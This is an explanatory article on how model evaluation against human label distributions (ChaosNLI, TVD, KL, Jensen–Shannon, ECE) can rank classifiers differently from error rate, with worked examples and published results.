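# Evaluating models against human label variation: why error rate and distributional distance can give different verdicts

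## Human votes, predicted probabilities and the measures that compare them

Developers train and test many language and image models on items that people have labelled, such as comments marked as toxic or harmless, photographs marked with the animal they show, and pairs of sentences marked with the relation between them. Where several people (annotators) label each item, the dataset's makers usually treat the most common label as correct. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which it gives that label. This works well when nearly all annotators agree, but it hides disagreement among them. Researchers increasingly also compare the probabilities a model gives to the labels with the share of annotators who chose each one. The two kinds of score can rank the same models differently.

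### Why people label the same item differently

Researchers have studied such splits closely in natural language inference (NLI). An annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One pair from MNLI, a widely used English dataset, has the premise "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again." and the hypothesis "Sir James thinks it's absurd." Of the five original annotators, three chose entailment and two chose neutral. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new votes each on this pair and about 3,100 others to build ChaosNLI. On the Sir James pair, 63 people chose entailment, 35 chose neutral and 2 chose contradiction.

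These shares, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.02, are the item's human label distribution. Its majority label, the one with the most votes, is entailment. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, treat the votes as draws from an underlying distribution for the whole population of annotators, so the observed shares are an estimate that improves with more votes. Five votes, for example, can only give shares in steps of 0.2. They concede that a single underlying distribution is a simplification, because if annotators fall into groups with different habits, the average may not describe any of the groups.

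A nod makes it likely, but not certain, that Sir James agrees, so the answer depends on how much certainty an annotator requires. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) classifies this pair as a case of uncertainty in the meaning of the sentences. The paper also reports pairs on which the labelling instructions give no guidance. One premise mentions that the father of Nur Jahan served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis says that her husband did. This could be a contradiction, or both men could have held the post at different times. Annotators cast 24 votes for entailment, 45 for neutral and 31 for contradiction. Other splits come from the habits of annotators. Many people overlook a small addition to an otherwise faithful hypothesis. For example, 97 of 100 accepted one that ended in "said the report", although the premise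 mentions no report.

People also hold different views on social and moral questions. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on matters such as irony, moral permissibility and social support. Their answers matched the benchmark's single correct label on 69.7% of trials on average, and on only 45% in the social support task, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this disagreement must come from poor labels. In the social support task, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labelled unsupportive, but participants rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

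Annotators are mostly confident in their labels even when their votes split, according to Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. They had the same five people label each of 225 pairs twice, once with a written premise and once with a photograph in its place, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. For the written pairs, average confidence was 5.39 where all five agreed and 4.67 where they split three to two. One item asked whether a dog playing with a football is happy. Three annotators chose neutral and two chose entailment, and each kept the same label when the photograph replaced the text. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly reports, from a statistical case study of NLI labels, that stable tendencies of particular annotators explained the disagreement better than random noise did.

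Some votes are plain mistakes, though. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to explain every label they gave to 500 NLI items. A month or more later, the same four judged all the explanations without knowing who had written them. When judging their own work, they upheld 1,712 of 1,933 explained labels, about 89%. One annotator had labelled a pair about Jesuits in Asia as entailment, with an explanation that had nothing to do with Jesuits. All four rejected that label, including the annotator who had given it.

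Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term human label variation for disagreement that is plausible and not caused by inattention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes the same distinction, and counts carelessness, misread instructions and faulty labelling software as sources of error. It also cites an estimate for two datasets of human judgements on AI answers: more than 30% of the examples contain disagreement, and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The distinction is hard to apply to vote counts alone because they do not show which votes were errors.

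### From raw scores to one label

A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all the labels, so the results add up to 1. They are also positive, and together they form the predicted distribution. The model's single answer is usually the label with the highest probability, ŷ = argmaxₖ qₖ.

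Language models that generate text need an extra step. Riedler and colleagues listed the three labels as options A, B and C, in random order to offset any bias toward a letter. They then applied the softmax to only the model's raw scores for those three letters as the next piece of text. The resulting probabilities are therefore relative to each other and exclude any chance that the model would write something else.

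### The majority label as target

In the formulas that follow, pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, qₖ is the model's probability for it, and N is the number of items. The majority label is y* = argmaxₖ pₖ. The error rate is the share of items on which the model's top label differs from it, and accuracy is one minus the error rate:

error rate = (number of items with ŷ ≠ y*) / N

Error rate depends only on whether a model's top label matches the human majority label. The model's probability for that label and the size of the majority make no difference. On the Sir James pair, a model that gives entailment a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.40, and each other label less, are equally right. One ChaosNLI pair, about a person gliding under a parachute, drew 50 votes for entailment and 50 for neutral. Nie and colleagues list entailment as its majority label, but if one annotator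 had switched from entailment to neutral, every model that answered entailment would have been wrong. A variant, the per-annotator error rate, counts the individual votes that differ from the model's answer. On the Sir James pair, "entailment" differs from 37 of the 100 votes, and no other answer does better.

Plank argues for looking beyond accuracy because data, training and evaluation all assume that every item has one true label. When several labels are plausible, accuracy still checks the model against one answer per item and doesn't show how reasonable or confident the model is. Several models may have high accuracy and still differ in everything else. Plank noted with some surprise that most papers on learning from disagreement still tested their methods against single labels, and recommended reporting measures based on the full human label distribution as well as accuracy. In 2022,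 it was an open question whether particular kinds of task call for particular measures.

### The full spread of votes as target

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

TVD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. A TVD of 0.2 means that moving 0.2 of probability between labels would turn the prediction into the human label distribution. For any yes-or-no question about the label, such as "is it either entailment or neutral?", the predicted and human probabilities of a yes then differ by at most 0.2. Papers compute TVD for each item and report the average. In the photograph version of Riedler and colleagues' task, Molmo2-8B was the most accurate of 13 models, at 61.8%. InternVL3.5-8B was 58.5% accurate but had the smallest average TVD, 0.388 against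 Molmo2-8B's 0.401. The two measures rank these models in opposite order, though both gaps are small for 225 items with five votes each.

Baan and colleagues call TVD a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the model reports the true probabilities. That holds when the target is the distribution itself, but not when it is one person's vote. Against a single vote for label y, TVD is 1 − q_y, so a model minimises its average TVD by putting all its probability on the majority label.

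Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions by ratio instead of by difference:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. A label that people chose but the model almost rules out can add a lot to it. For example, if 35 of 100 people choose neutral and the model gives it 0.001, that label alone adds about 3, with logarithms to base 2. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, and in the usual order each label's term is weighted by its share of the human votes. Some papers use base 2 and others use natural logarithms, which make the same divergence about 0.69 times as large, so KL figures from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same base.

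Cross-entropy is the closely related quantity that most classifiers minimise in training:

CE(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Cross-entropy equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of the votes, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which measures how spread out the votes are and is 0 when everyone agrees. For the Sir James pair, the entropy is 1.06 bits (using base-2 logs), so no model's cross-entropy on that pair can be lower. Since H(p) does not depend on the model, KL and cross-entropy rank models identically on the same votes. KL therefore matches a training objective that uses the full vote shares, which is why *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses it for evaluation. When the target is a single label y, cross-entropy reduces to −log q_y. Averaging this over all the individual votes gives the cross-entropy for the full vote shares, so cross-entropy, unlike TVD, remains a proper scoring rule when only single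 votes are available.

Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the one-sidedness of KL and its lack of a limit. It measures how far each distribution lies from their midpoint m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The midpoint is above zero wherever either distribution is, so no term can grow without limit. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence lies between 0 and 1. The Jensen–Shannon distance is its square root, √JS(p, q). Nie and colleagues and Riedler and colleagues both write "JSD" for the distance, while other papers use it for the divergence. A divergence of 0.04 and a distance of 0.2 describe the same gap on one item, so a reader who confuses the two measures will misjudge the model. The square root of an average divergence also doesn't generally equal the average distance.

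The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, adds up squared differences. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, computes it against the vote shares:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (qᵢₖ − pᵢₖ)²

Here i runs over the items. In the older form the target is a single outcome, with 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. If each annotator's vote in turn serves as the outcome, the average score on an item is Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ). The second sum depends only on the votes, so the two forms differ by a fixed amount on each item. For the Sir James pair that amount is 0.48, which is what a perfect forecast of the votes scores against individual annotators. A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing its target, because if the outcome is always the majority label, a model does best by giving that label a probability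 of 1.

### Measures over groups of items

Expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether a model's confidence, the probability of its top label, matches how often that label is right. A single item cannot settle this, so the procedure sorts the items into M groups (bins) by confidence. For each group Bₘ it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and it weights the gap by the group's share of the data:

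ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose 100 of 400 items fall into the top group, with an average confidence of 0.90, and the model gets 84 of them right. The gap is 0.06, and the group adds 0.015 to the total. Taking the absolute value of each gap keeps overconfidence in one group from cancelling underconfidence in another. A prediction normally counts as right if it matches the majority label, so even a model that reproduced the votes exactly would have a positive ECE on items people disagree on. An unskilled model can also have a low ECE. One that ignores its input and always returns the overall label frequencies has an ECE of about zero, because its constant confidence equals its accuracy.

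Entropy correlation tests whether a model spreads its probability on the same items on which people spread their votes. It is the Pearson correlation, across all items, between the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the predicted distribution:

r = cov(H(p), H(q)) / (sd(H(p)) · sd(H(q)))

The numerator is the covariance of the two entropies across items, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. With three labels, entropy ranges from 0 to 1.585 bits. The parachute pair has exactly 1 bit. A pair that asks whether a woman at a loom is sewing, with 35, 31 and 34 votes, has 1.58 bits. Kohli values the measure because it separates ambiguous items from clear ones, which is useful for deciding which cases to pass to a person. It ignores which labels receive the probability, so a model that matched the human votes but swapped the shares of entailment and neutral on every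 item would still have a perfect correlation. Riedler and colleagues used a rank-based version and found median correlations of only 0.235 for written premises and 0.147 for photographs across the models they tested.

Kohli sorts measures by their target, the majority label or the human label distribution. The part of the prediction that enters the calculation matters as much:

| Measure | What it uses from the model | Target | Range and best value |
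|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Top label | Majority label | 0 to 1, best 0 |
| TVD | All probabilities, item by item | Vote shares | 0 to 1, best 0 |
| KL divergence | All probabilities, item by item | Vote shares | 0 upwards, best 0 |
| Cross-entropy | All probabilities, item by item | Vote shares or one label | Upwards from the target's entropy |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | All probabilities, item by item | Vote shares | 0 to 1 in base 2, best 0 |
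| Brier score | All probabilities, item by item | Vote shares or one label | 0 to 2, best 0 for a fixed target |
| ECE | Top label and its probability, over groups of items | Majority label | 0 to 1, best 0 |
| Entropy correlation | Spread of the probabilities, over all items | Spread of the votes | −1 to 1, best 1 |

### Two readings of a predicted probability

ECE and the distances to the votes use the same predicted probabilities but rest on different interpretations of them, which Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) compare in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.63 on the Sir James pair. If that number is the model's confidence, the model should be right on 63% of all the items where its top probability is 0.63. If it is a forecast of votes, 63 of 100 annotators should choose entailment for this pair. Testing the first interpretation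 requires a large collection of items, while the second requires many annotators for the same item.

A model's probabilities can be read as a prediction of how people's votes will split or as the model's confidence that its answer is correct. The difference is clearest when a model gives each of three labels a probability of one third. This may mean that people would split evenly or that the model's answer is worthless, and the probabilities alone do not show which. Standard explanations of calibration do not resolve the ambiguity. Under one popular definition, an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, but the "event" could be the model answering correctly or a person choosing that label.

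They argue that training gives little support for reading predicted probabilities as confidence, because the usual method fits one function from inputs to probabilities and has no way to represent doubt about that function. Reading them as predicted human votes fits better, since the function does describe a spread of labels for each input. But most datasets record only one label per item, so a model is seldom trained on the variation it is supposed to predict. They recommend reserving the predicted distribution for human variation and estimating the chance of error by other means, such as a separate module that predicts mistakes or an ensemble of several models.

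This advice depends on the task. When the instructions prescribe one belief and the annotators apply it, there is no legitimate variation to predict, and Baan and colleagues accept that developers can then safely train the probabilities to act as confidence. Ying and colleagues make a similar point about tasks with an independent standard of correctness, such as proving theorems, where copying the spread of human answers would mean copying human errors.

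## One item with 100 votes: a wrong answer that is closer than a right one

Suppose 100 annotators label one NLI pair, and 62 choose entailment, 25 neutral and 13 contradiction, a split that Kohli describes as typical. The human label distribution is p = (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) and the majority label is entailment. Three invented models predict as follows:

| Model | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Top label | TVD | KL (nats) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
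|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Right | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.70, 0.18, 0.12 | Right | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | Wrong | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Model C gives the wrong answer, yet all three distances place it closer to the votes than Model A, which gives the right one. For TVD the arithmetic is:

TVD(p, A) = ½ (|0.62 − 0.98| + |0.25 − 0.01| + |0.13 − 0.01|) = ½ (0.36 + 0.24 + 0.12) = 0.36

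TVD(p, C) = ½ (|0.62 − 0.40| + |0.25 − 0.45| + |0.13 − 0.15|) = ½ (0.22 + 0.20 + 0.02) = 0.22

Model A puts 0.36 too much probability on entailment, and Model C puts 0.22 too little there. KL divergence, with natural logarithms, separates them much more sharply:

KL(p‖A) = 0.62 ln(0.62/0.98) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.01) + 0.13 ln(0.13/0.01) = −0.284 + 0.805 + 0.333 = 0.854

KL(p‖C) = 0.62 ln(0.62/0.40) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.13 ln(0.13/0.15) = 0.272 − 0.147 − 0.019 = 0.106

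Model A's TVD is about 1.6 times Model C's, but its KL divergence is eight times as large. Nearly all of Model A's KL divergence comes from neutral and contradiction, which 38 people chose and to which the model gives almost no probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, from the votes to the midpoint and from the prediction to the midpoint. For Model A the midpoint is (0.80, 0.13, 0.07), and the two divergences are 0.124 and 0.222 bits, which average 0.173. For Model C the midpoint is (0.51, 0.35, 0.14), and the two divergences are 0.039 and 0.038 bits.

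In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) propose a score called soft accuracy. For each label, it takes the smaller of the human share and the predicted probability, then adds these up. The result equals 1 − TVD. Model A scores 0.64 and Model C 0.78, so Model C predicts 78% of the votes correctly in this sense. Kurniawan and colleagues also prove that soft accuracy never exceeds one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. One minus the divergence is 0.83 for Model A and 0.96 for Model C. They warn that a poor prediction can therefore look nearly perfect on the Jensen–Shannon scale.

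### Half the gap between the two leading labels

A wrong top label requires a minimum distance from the votes. Call the majority label 1, and suppose the model's top label is some other label k, so that qₖ ≥ q₁. Then

p₁ − pₖ ≤ (p₁ − q₁) + (qₖ − pₖ) ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |pₖ − qₖ| ≤ 2 · TVD(p, q)

The first step adds qₖ − q₁, which is not negative. The last step holds because TVD is half of a sum that includes both absolute differences. Since p₁ − pₖ is at least the gap between the two leading labels, a wrong top label requires a TVD of at least half that gap, which here is (0.62 − 0.25)/2 = 0.185.

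The smallest change that produces a tie moves 0.185 of the probability from entailment to neutral, leaving both at 0.435. Any further movement makes the answer wrong, so a model with a TVD below 0.185 on this item must answer entailment. The same tied prediction sets the limit for KL divergence at 0.081 nats.

Nowak (2009), in *Plug-in Rules and the Histogram Classifier*, gives the version for two labels. If the true probability of one label is η, an estimate can produce the wrong label only if it is off by at least |η − ½|, which is again half the gap. An estimate on the correct side of one half can be far off without affecting the error rate, which is why Nowak concludes that classification is easier than estimating probabilities.

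A right answer on this item guarantees only that the TVD is at most 0.38, which is the TVD of a model that puts all its probability on entailment. That model's KL divergence is infinite. An answer with a TVD below 0.185 must be right and one with a TVD above 0.38 must be wrong, but between those values it can be either. Model A's 0.36 and Model C's 0.22 both fall in that range. On an item where all 100 people agree, a right answer can have an even larger TVD. For example, a prediction of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is still right, with a TVD of 0.66.

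### Averages over many items

Because every wrong answer needs at least half the gap, an average TVD limits the error rate if all the gaps are large:

error rate ≤ 2 · (average TVD) / (smallest gap)

The limit is loose. If 100 items all have the 62/25/13 split, a model that reproduces the votes exactly on 74 of them and predicts (0.43, 0.44, 0.13) on the other 26 has an average TVD of 0.049 and an error rate of 26%. Model A has an average TVD of 0.36 and an error rate of zero on the same items. Real datasets also contain items with almost no gap between the top two labels, and the limit is not useful for those. If every item split 51/47/2, a model could have an average TVD just above 0.02 and an error rate of 100%.

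To measure how closely accuracy and soft accuracy are related, Kurniawan and colleagues simulated 500 random pairs of human and predicted distributions, each covering 1,000 items with 10 or 100 labels. The correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.73. It was highest with 10 labels when both distributions put most of their probability on a few labels. The simulated predictions had no relation to the simulated votes, so these correlations don't show how strongly the scores agree for trained models.

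### Closer to the votes, with the same answers

Replacing Model A with Model B cuts the TVD from 0.36 to 0.08, but both models predict entailment. If predictions change this way across a whole dataset, the average TVD falls sharply while the error rate stays the same.

Trained models show nearly the same pattern. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* includes POPQUORN, a set of 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness on a five-level scale by about seven people. The paper compares a classifier trained on majority labels with one trained on the full vote shares. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 52.00% and 51.98%, but KL divergence was 0.430 for the first and 0.361 for the second.

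Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, found a larger drop on Italian recordings of acted emotions. Five listeners labelled each recording with one of seven emotions. The researchers trained small classifiers on the output of three existing speech models to predict either the winning emotion or the vote shares. Accuracy against the winning emotion, averaged over the seven emotions so that common ones would not dominate, was 0.731 for the classifiers trained on winners and 0.736 for those trained on shares. Training on shares lowered KL divergence from 1.223 to 0.510 and the Brier score from 0.236 to 0.162.

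More accurate probabilities can even produce more wrong labels. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, explains this through the variation in a model's estimates from one training sample to another. Suppose the item is reduced to a yes-or-no question, with 0.62 for entailment and 0.38 for anything else, and one training method's estimates average exactly 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the estimates follow a normal curve, about 11.5% of them fall below one half and give the wrong answer. A second method has the same standard deviation but overshoots to an average of 0.80. Its average squared error is about four times as large (0.042 against 0.010), yet it gives the wrong answer only about 0.1% of the time, because its average is farther from one half. Correcting the overshoot without reducing the variation would therefore produce more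 wrong answers.

### Corrected answers at the same distance

On an item with votes of 51/47/2, a model that predicts (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) is wrong, with a TVD of 0.03. If retraining changes its prediction to (0.54, 0.44, 0.02), the model is right, and the TVD is still 0.03. If 100 of 1,000 items change like this and the rest stay the same, the error rate falls by ten percentage points and the average TVD does not change.

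Error rate is most sensitive to small changes on items with close votes, where it is also least informative about a model's quality. The 62/25/13 item keeps its majority label unless at least 19 annotators switch from entailment to neutral. On the 51/47/2 item, three switches are enough. *STABLEVAL* (2026) formalizes this problem for rankings of AI systems. If an item's majority label depends on a single vote, dropping the annotator who cast it can flip the label, which can change the order of systems whose scores are close enough.

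An item with an exact tie has no majority label until a rule breaks the tie. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 28 exact ties among 3,000 ChaosNLI items, including one with 49 votes for neutral, 49 for contradiction and 2 for entailment. The dataset breaks these ties by the order in which a counting routine stored the labels. The paper tests a panel of nine language models that vote on each item. Reversing all 28 labels changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so exact ties are too rare to matter much with 100 votes per item.

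Ties matter more with five votes. In Giordano and colleagues' data, 715 of 6,902 clips had a tie for first place, and the researchers labelled each with whichever tied emotion came first in their list. The classifiers trained on winning labels matched the winner on 92.3% of the unanimous test clips but on 48.4% of the tied ones. A model that always named one of two joint winners, chosen at random, would score 50%. Training on the vote shares brought the predictions on tied clips closer to the votes but lowered the score against the winner. A classifier that splits its probability between two joint winners is marked correct only if the one it slightly prefers is also the one chosen by the tie-break.

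The error rate also counts a popular minority answer and an answer nobody chose as equally wrong. In Kohli's sample of 1,000 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, a panel of nine models unanimously rejected the majority label on 51 items. Of these, 36 came from the third of the sample with the most human disagreement. On average, 35.3% of the annotators had chosen the panel's wrong answer.

### Error against a randomly chosen annotator

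On a single item, the per-annotator error rate of an answer ŷ is 1 − p_ŷ. On the 62/25/13 item, this rate is 38% for entailment, 75% for neutral and 87% for contradiction. Models A and B both score 38%, and Model C scores 75%.

Friedman splits this error into two parts, an unavoidable one and an addition that applies only if the model's answer differs from the most probable label. With more than two labels the same split reads:

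1 − p_ŷ = (1 − p₁) + (p₁ − p_ŷ)

For Model C this is 0.38 + 0.37 = 0.75. The second part is the gap in vote share between the majority label and the model's answer, so a mistake adds more error when people agree more. Choosing the runner-up adds 0.37 on this item but only 0.04 on the 51/47/2 item, and a wrong answer on a unanimous item adds 1. Correcting answers on near-tied items therefore hardly changes the per-annotator error rate, much as it hardly changes the distance. The derivation of the half-gap bound also shows that the second part is at most twice the TVD. Averaged over a dataset, a model's per-annotator error therefore exceeds the unavoidable part by at most twice its average TVD, a result Nowak proves for two labels.

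Even a perfect forecaster, with a TVD of zero, has to give one answer, and 38 of the 100 annotators chose something else. Averaged over all items, this unavoidable error is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when the target is one person's label. For a dataset made up of a unanimous item, the 62/25/13 item and the 51/47/2 item, it is (0 + 0.38 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.29, so the best possible error rate against individual votes is 29%.

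*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) showed that, with two labels, researchers can estimate the Bayes error from the label probabilities without training a classifier. The estimate is only as accurate as those probabilities. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes the Bayes error as average label uncertainty and warns that plugging in soft labels directly can give an unreasonably high value. It lists the subjectivity of human labellers as one possible cause.

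A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to challenge the common claim that agreement between annotators is the limit for a model. On the 62/25/13 item, two people picked at random choose the same label with probability 0.62² + 0.25² + 0.13² = 0.464, so they disagree 53.6% of the time. A model that always answers entailment disagrees with a random person only 38% of the time. A model that picked its answer at random according to the vote shares would match the annotators' distribution exactly, but it would disagree with a random annotator 53.6% of the time, as often as two annotators disagree with each other.

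## ChaosNLI: nine classifiers ranked by accuracy and by distance

ChaosNLI, the source of the Sir James and parachute pairs, was also the first large test of whether classifiers that predict the majority label well come close to the full distribution of votes. The answer depended on the part of the dataset and the distance measure.

### How the votes were collected

Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI from 4,645 items in the development sets of three English datasets, SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. The premises in SNLI are photograph captions, and those in MNLI come from several genres of speech and writing. Each αNLI item gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the annotator picks the more likely of two events in between. ChaosNLI includes all 1,532 αNLI items, but only those SNLI and MNLI items whose majority label had three of the five original votes. This left 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599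 MNLI items, out of about 10,000 in each dataset. These two parts therefore contain far more disagreement than the datasets they come from. The average entropy of the votes was 0.80 bits in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, compared with 0.31 bits in a pilot that collected 50 new votes on each of 100 SNLI items where all five original annotators agreed.

Nie and colleagues screened annotators to limit careless votes, because majority voting would also have removed the disagreement they wanted to study. They first collected 50 votes on each of a set of easy items and kept the items on which more than 95% agreed. New annotators had to label five of these correctly to enter, and 39.9% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI work failed. The rest labelled 10 to 12 more with feedback and had to get at least 75% right. During the main task, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the system blocked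 anyone who fell below 75% or missed four in a row. The people who passed, between 1,639 and 1,903 for each part of the dataset, supplied 464,500 votes in about a month.

The majority label changed on 10.6% of αNLI items, 25.0% of SNLI items and 31.8% of MNLI items. For example, three of the five original annotators had accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The rates are high partly because the original labels were based on a 3–2 split or, in αNLI, on a single label. The changed items make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set.

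### Two rankings of the same models

Nie and colleagues tested nine classifiers built on language models, including base and large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT. For the SNLI and MNLI parts, they trained each classifier on more than 900,000 pairs with one label each, then compared its predicted distribution with the 100 votes. In the table, accuracy is the share of predictions that match the new majority label, and KL divergence uses natural logarithms.

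| Model | SNLI accuracy | SNLI Jensen–Shannon distance | SNLI KL | MNLI accuracy | MNLI Jensen–Shannon distance | MNLI KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.729 | 0.235 | 0.481 | 0.559 | 0.306 | 0.720 |
| XLNet-base | 0.737 | 0.233 | 0.512 | 0.589 | 0.307 | 0.793 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.754 | 0.229 | 0.505 | 0.592 | 0.307 | 0.781 |
| BERT-large | 0.738 | 0.230 | 0.502 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.845 |
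| XLNet-large | 0.781 | 0.226 | 0.505 | 0.619 | 0.312 | 0.882 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.787 | 0.221 | 0.494 | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.870 |
| BART | 0.783 | 0.220 | 0.471 | 0.592 | 0.317 | 0.885 |
| ALBERT | 0.781 | 0.235 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.316 | 0.862 |
| DistilBERT | 0.702 | 0.244 | 0.468 | 0.510 | 0.313 | 0.665 |
| Uniform guess | 0.537 | 0.383 | 0.546 | 0.463 | 0.302 | 0.356 |
| Second human group | 0.940 | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0.860 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

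A uniform guess has no top label, so its accuracy figures are the share of items with the most common majority label, which is neutral for SNLI and entailment for MNLI.

On the SNLI part, DistilBERT had the lowest accuracy and the worst Jensen–Shannon distance but the best KL divergence. A less confident model makes fewer of the near-zero predictions that KL penalises heavily. The rankings by accuracy and by Jensen–Shannon distance are similar, except that ALBERT was third in accuracy but eighth in Jensen–Shannon distance. Their rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean that more accurate models are always closer to the votes. The rank correlation between accuracy and KL is −0.22.

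On the MNLI part, RoBERTa-large was the most accurate model but had a worse Jensen–Shannon distance than BERT-base, which was second from last in accuracy. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.10 for Jensen–Shannon distance and −0.77 for KL, so more accurate models tended to have worse KL. The Jensen–Shannon distances differ little across models, spanning only 0.011, while accuracy spans 12.5 percentage points.

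On the MNLI part, a uniform guess was closer to the human votes than any of the nine models, by both distances. The KL divergence from the votes to a uniform guess is ln 3 minus the entropy of the votes, so it is small when people disagree a lot. The MNLI votes have an average entropy of about 0.74 nats, against 0.55 for SNLI, where every model beat the uniform guess. A model can therefore be much better than a uniform guess at predicting which label gets the most votes and still be farther from the distribution of votes.

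To estimate how close a model's predictions could come to the human label distribution, Nie and colleagues had a separate group of 100 people label 200 random items from each part. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups was 0.042 for αNLI, 0.061 for SNLI and 0.070 for MNLI, while the best model never got below 0.2. The two groups' majority labels matched on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, so an accuracy near 100% on MNLI is not achievable.

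### How much overconfidence explains

All nine classifiers learned from single labels, which pushes them to put nearly all the probability on one answer. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, compared the entropy of RoBERTa's predictions with that of the human votes on 500 random items from each of the SNLI and MNLI parts. The predictions averaged 0.345 nats on SNLI and 0.414 on MNLI, while the votes averaged 0.563 and 0.732.

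They then softened the predictions with one temperature until the average entropies matched. This cannot change a model's top label, so accuracy stayed at 71.0% on SNLI and 60.4% on MNLI. KL divergence fell from 0.548 to 0.281 on SNLI and from 0.799 to 0.324 on MNLI. Jensen–Shannon distance fell less, from 0.242 to 0.202 and from 0.308 to 0.233. If the second human group's score is the best achievable, overconfidence accounts for roughly 53% to 62% of the excess KL but only 22% to 31% of the excess Jensen–Shannon distance. These shares are approximate because the human scores come from a different sample of items.

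The rest of the gap comes from probability on the wrong labels or the wrong items. Softening lowers the model's confidence everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues found that it left no confident predictions even where people agreed. A related method, which moves a fixed share of probability from the top label to all labels, also produced splits that people rarely make. Annotators usually hesitate between neutral and one other label, so the smaller of their entailment and contradiction shares averages only 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the smoothed model. Even after softening, RoBERTa's KL on the MNLI items was only slightly below the roughly 0.37 of a uniform guess.

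Later models are overconfident too. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes RoBERTa-large and the newer DeBERTa-v3 as severely overconfident on ChaosNLI before any correction. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions. Its Jensen–Shannon distance on ChaosNLI was 0.371, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 0.220. Their method, which adjusts the model's internal activations but not its weights, reached 0.198.

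### Accuracy on clear and disputed items

Nie and colleagues also divided the SNLI and MNLI items into groups of about equal size by the entropy of their votes. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least, where most models scored below 60%. Most errors on these benchmarks are therefore on items with a narrow majority, and Nie and colleagues doubt that comparing models on such items is useful.

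Jensen–Shannon distance also generally got worse as human disagreement increased. Kohli found a similar pattern for the panel of nine language models. The average TVD between the panel's votes and the human votes was 0.192 on the third of items with the most human agreement, 0.261 on the middle third and 0.345 on the third with the least. The panel's members tended to choose the same label even when people were split.

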